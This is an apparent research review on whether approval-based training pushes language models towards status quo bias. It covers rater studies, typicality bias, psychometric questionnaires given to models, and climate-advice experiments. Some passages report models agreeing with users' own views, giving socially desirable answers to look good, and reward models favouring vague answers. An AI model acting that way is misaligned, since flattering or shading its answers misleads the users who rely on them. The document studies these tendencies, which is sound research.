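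Suppose raters prefer answers that were already probable before training, so that part of the reward is a constant, $c$, times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability. In the formula for the trained model, this raises each starting probability to the power $1 + c/\beta$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If $c = \beta$, the starting probabilities are squared. A model that starts with a 60% chance of defence and a 40% chance of criticism then ends up at 69% and 31%, without any rater preferring defence as such.

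So a preference for the familiar amplifies the starting model's lean, whichever way it goes. That lean may not be towards existing arrangements, since complaints about unequal schools are as familiar as arguments for local control. The preference would count against unusual proposals, such as choosing pupils for every school by national lottery, but also against an original defence of the current system. I expect it to make models conventional in both their praise and their complaints, and to favour the status quo mainly over reforms that few people have written about.

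### Is the middle of opinion close to current law?

In a democracy, laws often result from bargaining between people who disagree. If raters resemble the public, the answer that annoys the fewest of them may be close to the existing compromise. This is probably the most natural way for approval to favour existing arrangements, because it doesn't require raters to value the status quo for its own sake.

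Suppose the law closes 30% of the funding gap between rich and poor districts, while the typical rater wants to close 50%. If raters approve less of a recommendation the further it is from their own view, training will favour answers that recommend closing about 50%, which would mean changing the law. The model would then defend the law only where it already matches the typical rater's view, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

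The effect also depends on whose opinions the raters represent. If most raters are American, training pulls the model towards the middle of American opinion, even when the user asks about schools in France. Such a model might seem to defend the status quo in the United States and support reform elsewhere. If a model endorsed each country's arrangements equally, this pull could explain it only if the raters came from all those countries or the model had learned to adjust for the user's country.

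### Does withholding a verdict leave things as they are?

Someone who asks a model whether to sign a petition against a funding law, and gets a careful summary of both sides, may well do nothing, which leaves the law in place. If this happens often enough, the model could help preserve existing arrangements without endorsing them.

The asymmetry here comes from how laws change, not from what raters like. Even the symmetric version of the school example produces it, because more than half of the answers end up balanced. The asymmetry reverses for a law that lapses unless the legislature renews it, because a user who stays at home makes the lapse slightly more likely.

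Reward models may push further towards non-committal answers than people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models scoring vague, general answers above the specific ones that human evaluators preferred. In the one-word experiment, "depends" was among the few replies that scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst. This tendency does not make a model call the system fair. Avoiding sides could still help preserve existing arrangements, but only if users respond to balanced answers by doing nothing.

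### Asymmetries that favour criticism

The simplest asymmetry is in who the raters are. If the approval scores stay as they were originally, but 50% of the raters are critics, 30% defenders and 20% moderates, then at a beta of 0.1 the model gives the critical answer 43% of the time, the balanced answer 48% and the defending answer 9%. Moving a tenth of the raters from defenders to critics shifts the answers much more than the extra tolerance did, and in the opposite direction.

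*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* replicated an experiment on system justification and found that its participants did not, on average, endorse system-justifying beliefs. A pool of raters with similar views would reward criticism, at least of society in general.

The conditions under which people rate answers could also favour critical ones. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* hypothesises that people accept the status quo by default and reject system-justifying beliefs only when doing so has few enough drawbacks, or enough benefits, to make up for the lost comfort. Choosing a critical answer on a rating form has almost no drawbacks. Someone who would never complain to a school board, for fear of her neighbours, can privately choose an answer that criticises the board.

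Defending an unequal arrangement can also sound callous towards the people who do badly from it, and raters instructed to avoid harmful or demeaning answers may mark such a defence down. The Pell Grant problem can also favour criticism, when an arrangement greatly benefits a few people and slightly harms everyone else. Most raters then have a mild reason to prefer criticism, and comparisons give little extra weight to the strong objections of those who benefit.

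People tend to reveal what they think when they ask a question. "Is it fair that schools in rich districts get more money?" sounds like a complaint, and a rater who likes agreeable answers will probably prefer one that criticises the funding system. Shapira and colleagues note that this kind of bias can favour opposite positions on the same topic, depending on what each user seems to believe. They also conjecture that it is stronger when users rate answers to their own questions, as with thumbs-up buttons. If so, training on users' ratings would make a model criticise school funding more to people who resent it and defend it more to people who approve of it.

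## Do raters prefer balanced and familiar answers?

In the invented school example, the balanced answer had the highest average approval because nobody disliked it much. Real ratings of political answers follow a similar pattern, although real raters tolerate answers from the other side more than the invented raters did.

### Balanced answers and one-sided answers

The most detailed evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, who had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and the Electoral College. The researchers collected ten questions on each issue, nearly all of them lightly edited Reddit posts. Some were neutral ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?") and others were loaded ("How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?").

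Five chatbots gave their default answers to every question. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote three more. Two argued for one side each, stating their arguments as facts without disclaimers. The third was a balanced answer, which gave each side an equally long paragraph and ended with the trade-offs.

Participants stated their own position on four issues, then read one answer about each without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. Five were about the answer: that they approved of it, that it was fair, that it included their view, that it was biased against their view, and that it summarised the issue well. The other two were about trusting the AI and using it again. Ratings on all seven tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers mainly reported approval, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 on which one step of the original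 scale equals 0.25.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

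People liked answers that argued their own side best, but only by about 0.06, or a quarter of a step, over the balanced answer. They liked the balanced answer about 0.2 more than the answer arguing the other side. So the balanced answer has the highest average approval when raters are politically mixed, even though neither side likes it best. Based on the approval scores in the table, a one-sided answer would have a higher average only if more than about 78% of the raters were on that side.

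This supports the hypothesis's first premise for a mixed group of raters. Users who give thumbs-up ratings may be less mixed, because the people who ask how a $15 minimum wage could benefit anyone are probably mostly on one side of that debate.

Balanced answers also lost more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, the balanced answer got 26% less approval from conservatives than the answer arguing their side. On moving police funding to social services, it got 14% less from liberals than the answer arguing theirs. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side. People rated balanced answers almost as fair as answers that took their own side (the difference was at most 2% on average), so asking raters about fairness would reward balance more than asking about approval.

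The design may slightly favor balanced answers. An answer that takes a side but acknowledges objections might get more approval than one that presents its opinions as facts. For example, liberals approved of GPT's default answers more than they did of the balanced answers, while conservatives' approval of the default answers was still 0.60.

### Why people liked or disliked the answers

Participants also explained their ratings in writing. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments on answers that people had rated very highly (an average of at least 0.75 over the seven statements) or very poorly (0.25 or less). The table gives the percentage of comments that mentioned each reason.

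| Reason | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Liked:* clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| *Liked:* presents both sides | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| *Liked:* agrees with me | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| *Liked:* takes a reasoned position | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| *Disliked:* one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| *Disliked:* unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| *Disliked:* generic | 15% | 12% | 18% |
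| *Disliked:* false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Complaints of false balance came from people who thought one side was simply wrong. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". But participants gave very poor ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 14% of one-sided ones. If 10% of the very poorly rated balanced answers drew this complaint, it applied to about one balanced answer in 250. Raters who mark a chatbot down for not taking a side seem too rare to offset the many who rate it higher for that.

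Of the comments on balanced answers that raters disliked, 45% called the answers one-sided, even though each side got the same amount of space. This may be because people with strong views tend to see even-handed news reports as biased against them, a well-known finding that Stray and colleagues mention.

### The perceived-slant study

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans compare answers from different models side by side and judge each answer's political slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

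The researchers then instructed models to be neutral, which reduced the slant that people, especially Republicans, perceived. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and trusted them more. These answers were more likely to contain words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that there was no consensus. An Alibaba model's answer called for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning.

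A later round of the study, in summer 2025, suggests an even stronger preference for neutrality. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged unslanted, whereas Stray and colleagues' participants slightly preferred answers from their own side.

One possible reason for the difference is that participants in Hall's study judged both slant and quality. Someone who agrees with an answer may call it unslanted and rate its quality highly because they agree with it. The experiment with neutral instructions avoids this problem because the researchers changed the answers themselves. However, it compared neutral answers with the models' usual ones, which most people already found left-leaning, not with answers written to match each reader's views.

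Hall suggests in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that people may favour neutral answers when they stop to judge them, yet enjoy agreement more in the middle of a conversation. Hall cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics. If Hall is right, paid raters who compare answers carefully will reward balance more than users who click a thumbs-up button.

### Who the raters are

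Both studies surveyed Americans who were not working for a chatbot developer. Stray and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Most were women, and the average age was 40. The researchers set quotas, aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, because earlier pilot studies had attracted too many liberals. They later raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. A developer who recruited raters through Prolific without quotas could easily end up with a left-leaning group.

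Developers' raters can be a much smaller group, such as the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT. If those contractors had the same likes and dislikes as Stray and colleagues' participants, a one-sided answer would have had the highest average approval whenever at least 32 of the 40 agreed with it. That could easily happen on an issue that closely divides the public but not young, online workers.

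### Measuring the preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured typicality bias, the preference for familiar text. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They used two base models to measure how predictable each answer was, assuming that typical text is easy to predict for a model trained on an enormous amount of text.

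More predictable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the strength of this typicality bias as alpha, the constant called $c$ in the earlier example, where zero would mean no bias. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each plus or minus 0.07.

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but every token (a word or part of a word) in one is about 1.65 times as probable as those in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an alpha of 0.57 means that raters pick the more predictable answer about 57% of the time. This bias is small in a single comparison, but optimisation can magnify it. As an invented example, if defences of local school funding were 10% more predictable per token than criticisms, the bias would add about 0.057 to the reward for defences. At a beta of 0.1, training would then make defences about 1.8 times as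 common relative to criticisms as they were before. In reality, criticisms might be the more predictable of the two.

The estimate may also include some legitimate preferences. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear writing is often predictable. Zhang and colleagues also didn't select the pairs for political content. On political questions, a rater who strongly disagrees with an answer may care much less about how familiar it sounds.

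### Getting around typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining. When they asked a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke about a mug every time. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it answers a request for one joke with the best-known joke and a request for a range of jokes with a varied list. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

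*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking a model to list all the answers it could, so the probabilities may not be essential. Tuned models don't always lack variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared the outputs of four small tuned models with human data. On survey questions, three of the models repeated themselves more than people did. On programming problems, some models were less varied than people and others were more varied.

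Researchers could use the same trick on political questions. If a chatbot always gives a balanced answer about school funding, but lists blunt criticisms and unusual reforms when asked for five views, then training has made those answers less common without removing them. Ordinary users would still see the bias, because they usually ask for one answer.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Typicality bias probably matters most when raters have no strong opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often lack strong opinions on abstract or value-laden questions. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

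Other raters form a preference on the spot, based on whatever they notice. Others have stable preferences but interpret the question differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The paper proposes checking for these problems by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers.

The paper accepts training on a weak preference, such as when someone picks one answer in 75% of contexts, if the person is weighing relevant considerations differently each time. It objects to treating choices as preferences when the person has no underlying preference, or when the choices depend on irrelevant features such as wording and order.

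Random ratings would mostly cancel out in a large dataset, so the direction of the inconsistency matters more than the amount. The paper reports that inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction in the two datasets it analysed. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in average ratings is stronger evidence of a lean, because removing raters at random would also flip some close votes.

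### Do AI raters have the same preferences?

Developers who replace human raters with AI raters can't assume that the two will agree. Hall writes that language models' judgements of political slant often differ from those of the American public.

One possible difference is that models fail to notice when someone is taking a side. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small tuned models label 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". According to the dataset's existing labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion. Zephyr labeled 27.9% as "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9% that way. All three used "none" too often. Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its share of "against" labels to 37.1%, while letting it reason first raised it to 53.9%.

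Kotte calls this neutrality bias, but random mistakes would also make a model undercount the largest category, and a model with a left-wing lean might be worse at recognising opposition to abortion in particular. Zephyr had the most preference training and made the largest error, which fits the hypothesis, but the three models also differ in their base models and data. Labelling a tweet "none" is different from preferring neutral answers. An AI rater with this problem might reward a one-sided answer because it mistook that answer for a neutral one.

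*Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers better evidence on whether post-training makes AI raters prefer familiar text. It followed two families of open models from base model through instruction tuning to direct preference optimisation. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the tuned models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% to 25% less in the other. Nearly all of that change came with instruction tuning, before the models had been trained on any preferences.

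The models' judgements changed much less. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, tuning did not raise any model's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point in the main estimates. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Tuning did make the models' choices depend more on a story's length and on which story came first. So if an AI rater favours familiar text, it may have learned to do so as a base model, as Christian and colleagues suspected of reward models. The result might not hold for larger models or for political arguments.

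### Approval of answers that defend the system

These studies support the claim that training on human approval makes models avoid taking sides, provided the raters are politically mixed. Familiarity has a smaller effect, which could favour either side of an argument. Whether raters agree with an answer matters most when they share a view. All of these effects can occur even if raters don't care whether a policy is already in place.

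The two large surveys divided answers into left and right, and neither compared approval of answers that defend existing arrangements with approval of answers that criticise them. Either side's answer can defend existing arrangements, as the conservative answer does on the Electoral College and the liberal answer does on ending birthright citizenship.

Stray and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could re-sort the answers by whether they defend current policy. If people tolerate defences more than criticisms, liberals should mind the conservative answer on the Electoral College less than conservatives mind the liberal one. On birthright citizenship, conservatives should be more tolerant than liberals. If the same side is more tolerant on both issues, the difference has more to do with politics than with the status quo. Two issues are too few to settle this, but the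 dataset has 20, and several others also involve a choice between a current policy and a specific change.

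## How do models answer questionnaires about hierarchy, authority and fairness?

The most direct way to test whether chatbots call existing arrangements just would be to give them the scales psychologists use for people. A literature search found no study that gave a language model the General or Economic System Justification Scale. The closest evidence comes from studies that gave models scales for authoritarianism, social dominance, sexism, racism and moral values.

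These scales miss much of what bears on whether a model justifies the status quo. *A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) lists fairness, legitimacy, deservingness and entitlement among the judgements the theory covers. For example, a model can reject obedience to leaders and still answer that rich districts deserve their better schools.

### Authoritarianism

The most thorough test is *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes. It tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States for aggression (support for harming people when authorities approve), submission to authorities, and conventionalism (commitment to traditional social norms). Conventionalism is the closest of these to defending the status quo, though a traditionalist may also want to undo recent reforms.

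The researchers used four methods:

- In the closed format, models rated their agreement with statements from 15 survey datasets by choosing from fixed options.
- In the open format, models reasoned in writing about the same statements, and three other models judged whether they agreed.
- In 120 invented scenarios, models chose one of five actions.
- In the realistic format, models answered 1,000 requests for political writing, such as a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. A judge model looked for authoritarian views that the answer endorsed without enough criticism.

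Every model gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to the questionnaires. In the open format, most models gave them 15% to 31% of the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast did so 52% of the time and the Russian model GigaChat 79%. On the realistic requests, no model did so more than about 8% of the time.

The open figures are rough. An answer was flagged only if all three judges agreed, and they caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers while wrongly flagging 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for these errors. For example, if the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimated true rate would be (10 − 3)/(38 − 3), or 20%. Each extra percentage point of flagged answers adds almost three points to the estimate, so the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated rate is 21%, with an interval from 11% to 42%.

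Conventionalism nearly disappeared when models answered realistic requests, with no model expressing it in more than 0.8% of its answers. In the invented scenarios that tested for it, models chose conventionalist actions roughly 15% to 31% of the time. Einwiller and colleagues also looked separately at the 115 realistic requests most likely to draw out authoritarian views and found no consistent increase in authoritarian answers, so a lack of openings to defend tradition may not explain the drop.

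The benchmark has no human comparison group, but *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes a study that compared models with people. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok completed a 22-statement scale of right-wing authoritarianism, and under neutral prompts they scored roughly half as high as typical humans. This is compatible with the benchmark's results, because a model can agree with many authoritarian statements and still agree with fewer than most people do.

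However, one of the study's baseline prompts told the model, "You have no particular political bias." A model could take this as an instruction to avoid strong views, so the prompt isn't a neutral baseline. The models' scores also changed easily with the prompt. When told to answer as an extremely conservative American, the models scored unrealistically high on the same scale.

### Scores at different stages of training

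Einwiller and colleagues also tested four versions of one small open model, Olmo 3 7B, from different stages of its training. Of the existing questionnaire studies, this one comes closest to testing whether approval-based training is the cause. The table gives the percentage of answers that expressed conventionalism or submission.

| Stage | Conventionalism, closed | Conventionalism, open | Submission, closed | Submission, open |
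|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5 | 29.1 | 37.4 | 15.7 |
| After instruction tuning | 48.5 | 59.0 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 58.2 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 13.6 |
| After program-checked rewards | 54.3 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 8.3 |

The finished model expressed more conventionalism than the base model in both the closed and open formats. In the open format, the whole increase occurred during instruction tuning. Direct preference optimisation, the approval-based stage, lowered conventionalism in the open format but raised it in the closed one. It lowered submission in both.

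Even these patterns may be noise. The confidence interval for the base model's conventionalism in the open format runs from 0% to 86%. In the closed format, a model that picked options at random would score about 45%, close to the base model's 42.5%, so the base model may not have been answering the questions. On realistic requests, estimated conventionalism was zero at all four stages. This is weak evidence about one small model, but it provides little support for the hypothesis.

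### Moral values and hierarchy

Models' moral judgements also look more egalitarian than traditional. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that researchers had shown to a representative sample of Americans. Compared with those Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Among models from the same developer, the larger ones differed more from people.

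People who care a great deal about fairness can disagree about whether society is fair. One may condemn unequal school funding, while another may defend it because they think each town is entitled to its own taxes.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a much wider set of 45 questionnaires, including scales for social dominance, belief in a just world, right-wing authoritarianism and sexism. They looked for what the answers have in common, and their result makes all such scores harder to interpret.

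### One dimension behind many questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave models one statement at a time and asked for a single number in response. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of questionnaire scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination explained 47.1% of the variance. If scores on the 45 questionnaires had been unrelated, it would have explained less than 10%.

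To find out what the component represented, the researchers had three psychology interns rate 300 statements without seeing the models' answers. Two properties of the statements mattered after adjusting for the others. Models at one end of the component were more willing to claim feelings and other inner experiences, and less willing to endorse socially desirable statements. The component also correlated strongly (0.91) with scores on a questionnaire designed to detect people trying to look good.

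Social desirability bias, which is answering to look good rather than to be accurate, is only part of the explanation. The six properties the interns rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements tracked the component. The strongest associations the paper highlights are with questionnaires on topics such as empathy, mindfulness and emotion, so the component may matter less for questionnaires on social dominance or belief in a just world.

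One of the 45 questionnaires asks about "gavagai", a word with no meaning. It was designed to show that people will give orderly answers even about something meaningless. Forty-five of the 50 models answered every statement on it. A usable rating is therefore not evidence that a model has an attitude.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Some models also seem to agree with statements regardless of content. The benchmark by Einwiller and colleagues includes two versions of the Belief in a Dangerous World scale, with nearly identical statements. Five of the ten statements describe the world as dangerous and the other five as safe.

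Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers on a scale are with one another, and values above 0.7 are usually acceptable. For one version, the researchers list no reverse-scored statements, and the models' closed answers had an alpha of 0.89. For the other version, they reversed the five "safe" statements, as the meaning requires, and alpha was −0.20.

The most likely explanation is that models that agreed more with "the world is dangerous" also agreed more with "the world is safe". The different answer options in the two versions may also have contributed. On a system justification scale made up entirely of favourable statements, this tendency to agree with opposing statements could easily look like a belief that society is fair.

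### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Questionnaire scores are useful in studying people partly because they predict behavior. In the benchmark, closed scores didn't predict how authoritarian a model's answers to realistic requests were (the median correlation was 0.01). Open scores were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.65, but with only 14 models the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.91.

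*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on sexism, racism and morality scales with their responses to everyday tasks. The scales initially seemed to work. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, as people do, and most models answered reworded statements about as consistently as people did.

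On both the sexism and racism scales, models with lower scores tended to show more bias in a related task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to white and Black users, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were.

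The racism result is the most relevant to system justification, because the scale includes a statement blaming Black Americans' disadvantage on a lack of effort. A model that rejects this statement but recommends poorer neighbourhoods to Black users helps maintain an existing inequality without calling it fair.

Jung and colleagues used only one task per scale, and warm words in a reference letter are an indirect sign of sexism, so other tasks might match the scores better. But the gap they found between scores and task results fits other research. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues found that models that appear unbiased when tested directly still show bias in their word associations and in their choices between people.

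The order of the answer options can also change a model's answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism statements. But Einwiller and colleagues found that reversing the options barely changed models' average scores. Both results can be right, since changes in individual answers may cancel out in an average, particularly when agreeing with some statements raises the score and agreeing with others lowers it.

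### Low scores could come from seeking approval

A model that strongly disagrees that some groups of people are inferior to others may be rejecting hierarchy, or it may have learned that agreeing with such a statement gets a very low rating. Few raters would approve of an answer that ranks social groups, and safety training also penalises demeaning answers. Training against such answers would not necessarily make the model more critical of a real hierarchy, such as the funding gap between rich and poor school districts.

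Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that their results may arise because a blunt statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's guardrails, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Training can also be very narrow. Einwiller and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to always oppose the death penalty, which would lower its authoritarianism score on some statements without changing much else.

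Statements about system justification are much less offensive than statements about social dominance. Both agreeing and mildly disagreeing that society is generally fair sound polite. A model that gave the answers people approve of could therefore score very low on social dominance and fairly high on system justification. So the low scores on authoritarianism don't refute the hypothesis, but they don't support it either, because a model that gave consistently egalitarian answers would also score low.

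### Making it harder to look good

Psychologists partly correct for social desirability bias by making people choose between statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this method on nine models with a personality questionnaire. The researchers had two language models rate how desirable each statement was, from 1 to 9. They then built 30 pairs, each with two statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points.

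Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities. It answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, telling the model to make a good impression significantly shifted the scores in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

The matched pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the personalities the researchers had assigned, perhaps because models gave 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment also shows only that the method resists instructed faking. A model that always gives desirable answers, even when told to be honest, might show no difference between the two conditions.

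Adapting the method to system justification would be difficult because people disagree about what is desirable. A conservative rater may find the statement "society is generally fair" admirable, while a liberal rater may find it complacent. Researchers would need each group to rate desirability, and should keep only the pairs that both groups consider well matched.

### How to give a model the system justification scale

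Researchers who give the general scale to a model should name the country and year in each statement, as in "In 2026, French society is generally fair". They should use several countries with different institutions and compare how different versions of a model answer about the same country, because a model that calls Denmark fairer than North Korea isn't showing bias.

Only two of the eight statements criticise society, so a model that agrees with everything would appear to justify the system unless each statement is paired with its opposite. Suppose a model gives 7 out of 9 to "French society is generally fair" and 6 to "French society is generally unfair". Reversing the 6 gives 4, so the model's system justification score is 5.5, not 7. The average of its original answers is 6.5, and the 1.5 points above the midpoint measure its tendency to agree with any statement. Researchers should also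 report how often the model answers 5, since a model that avoids taking sides would give that answer constantly.

Each statement needs paraphrases, because the original scale is probably in the training data, and the answer options should appear in both orders. With 16 statements, three wordings, two orders, five countries, four stages of training and ten repetitions, the test would collect 19,200 short answers. This is feasible, since Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos describe a study that collected over 10,000 in less than two hours.

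The four stages should include the base model and the versions immediately before and after approval-based training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers should first show them a few completed questions on unrelated subjects. They should also include statements with obvious answers, because a base model that answers at random will average about 5, which would otherwise look like a moderate position.

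Finally, researchers should ask the same model versions ordinary questions, such as "Is the French school system fair?" People from across the political spectrum should then judge whether each answer defends the system, without knowing which version wrote it.

| Change after approval-based training | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| More agreement with favourable statements, less with critical ones, and more defence in open answers | Training made the model justify the system |
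| More agreement with both kinds of statement | Training made the model more agreeable |
| More answers of 5, and more balanced open answers | Training made the model avoid taking sides |
| Higher scores on the scale, but no change in open answers | Training changed how the model answers questionnaires |
| Less agreement with favourable statements, more with critical ones, and more criticism in open answers | Training made the model more critical, contrary to the hypothesis |

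Another useful test would be to repeat the scale with an instruction to make a good impression, as Okada and colleagues did. If the model's system justification score rises, it has learned that people like answers that defend society. If the score falls, it has learned that people prefer criticism, and the effect would run opposite to the hypothesis.

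## Do models favour whatever policy is already in place?

To tell whether a model prefers a policy because it is already in place, researchers have to keep the policy's merits the same and change only whether it exists yet. Questionnaires about society in general can't do that, but recent studies of climate policy, Swiss referenda and moral dilemmas come close. In each, at least some models preferred to leave things as they were, though part of that preference may be a tendency to answer "no".

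Even before these studies, people suspected that chatbots favoured modest reforms too heavily. In 2024 van der Ven analysed four chatbots' answers to questions about nine environmental issues. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions over radical ones, and stressed the responsibility of governments while playing down that of businesses and investors. This is weak evidence of status quo bias, because an incremental reform is still a change and may well be the better idea. A model would also tend to suggest modest reforms if it repeated familiar proposals. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that they often gave progressive answers, so models do not generally oppose environmental reform.

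### The same trade-off as an old policy and a new one

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo ran a more direct test, published in 2026 as *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of their prompts. When a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

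The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented every version both as a new plan and as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

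The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. The two versions of each trade-off were otherwise the same, so the framing must have changed the advice in at least 36% of the pairs. Differences between the six chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

A green or left-wing lean can't explain this gap. A chatbot that put emissions first would oppose the turbine pause in both versions, and one that put birds first would support it in both. But some of the gap could come from chatbots declining to take sides. If many of the answers about new plans were "unclear", the chatbots were partly just not recommending change, which is different from recommending against it.

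### Why 70% and 34% don't give 7.5

The study reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans than for new ones, but recommendation rates of 70% and 34% give a ratio of roughly 4.5. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are 70/30, or about 2.33, for existing plans and 34/66, or about 0.52, for new ones.

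Both ratios can be correct. The 4.5 compares two overall averages. The reported 7.5 probably comes from a regression that compares answers to similar questions from the same chatbot. Averaging over questions with very different baseline rates makes an odds ratio smaller. Here is an invented example with two equally common kinds of trade-off.

| Trade-off | Go ahead if new | Go ahead if existing | Odds ratio |
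|---|---|---|---|
| Large sacrifice | 11% | 48% | 7.5 |
| Small sacrifice | 57% | 91% | 7.5 |
| Average of the two | 34% | 69% | 4.4 |

In the regression, existing status multiplies the odds by 7.5 for both kinds of trade-off, but the averages give an odds ratio of only 4.4. If the researchers left "unclear" answers out of the regression, that could have changed the ratio.

Models endorsed existing plans about twice as often as new ones. They advised keeping things as they were at most about 68% of the time (the average of 70% and 66%), also about twice as often as they advised change. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that models were "7.5 times more likely to advise 'stay the course' than 'change'", but neither figure means that.

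### Cars, recipes and heating

The policy trade-offs were part of a larger project, with 7,548 queries and 54,888 prompts across 11 models. The evidence for status quo bias is weaker in the rest of the project. Chatbots suggested vegetarian or vegan recipes 40% of the time and heat pumps 21% of the time, and the researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in either case.

Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. That advice makes sense, because someone who already drives an electric car has probably worked out where to charge it.

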